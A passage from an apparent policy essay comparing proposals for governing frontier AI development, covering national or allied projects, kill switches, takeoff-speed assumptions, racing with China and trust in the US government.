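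| Bostrom's company with shareholders worldwide | Slightly more than other companies, if cautious investors have votes | Better than a company alone, if the host state helps | The host government and perhaps a multi-country kill switch | Investors, in proportion to wealth | Mostly, though protection from seizure is weak |

The cases that require the least change do badly on consent and on the incentive to be safe, while those that do best on both require governments to give up something they value. Belfield found much the same trade-off when ranking three kinds of project.

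### Where the proposals agree and why they differ

The proposals overlap more than the disagreements between them suggest. Aschenbrenner, Amodei, MacAskill and Belfield all want the state to help protect model weights, and all would offer benefits to countries outside the project. Amodei, Kokotajlo and Bostrom want people outside the developer to be able to examine or block dangerous models. Even Aschenbrenner, who trusts the US government most, wants the Senate to confirm the project's leaders. The main exception is the 2024 commission's plan, which had no safeguards.

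Some of the disagreement stems from different expectations about takeoff speed. In Gan's 18-month scenario, AI is only halfway to surpassing human scientists after 15 months and covers the other half in the last three months, which contain three-quarters of the danger. A court needed about six months to rule on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Someone who expects such a fast finish will want safeguards in place beforehand, such as kill switches, evaluators with real authority or a single project that can stop without its rivals' agreement. Cowen and Thierer expect something closer to an ordinary technology, so they can rely on competition, courts and general laws. MacAskill has become less sure that the world needs a monopoly because he now thinks a mild intelligence explosion is more likely.

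People who agree about the technology differ in what they believe about China. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect superintelligence to determine who has power and fear that a dictatorship will get it first, so they want a lead. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect China to sabotage any bid for one. Tegmark and the supporters of MAGIC think China would restrain itself if it understood the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race, so acting on the belief that China will never stop can help make it true.

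Gan's figures give a rough idea of what China's cooperation could be worth. A speed limit on American companies could last only as long as their lead. In Gan's table, even a full year's lead would mean a 47% risk, compared with 6% if there were no time limit, and the actual lead is three to eight months. On these numbers, a domestic slowdown would help, but an agreement with China would help considerably more. Someone who thinks safety research would achieve little in the extra years, or that China would cheat, would value an agreement much less.

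The last major difference is how far people trust the US government, and how much this matters depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so merging the American projects could reduce that risk by at most 10 percentage points. If they thought a merger would raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by more than that, and considered the two outcomes equally bad, they should oppose it. In Gan's baseline, a monopoly with no foreign rival would choose the same pace as companies under a common speed limit, which would cut the risk by 69 points. Someone who believed Gan's figures might accept a single project even under a president they deeply distrusted.

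The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is a reason to trust the government less, and OpenAI's accidents that year are a reason to trust companies less. The allied plans appeal most to people who want the US to lead but not to decide everything alone, though MacAskill's plan relies much less on American good faith than Belfield's.
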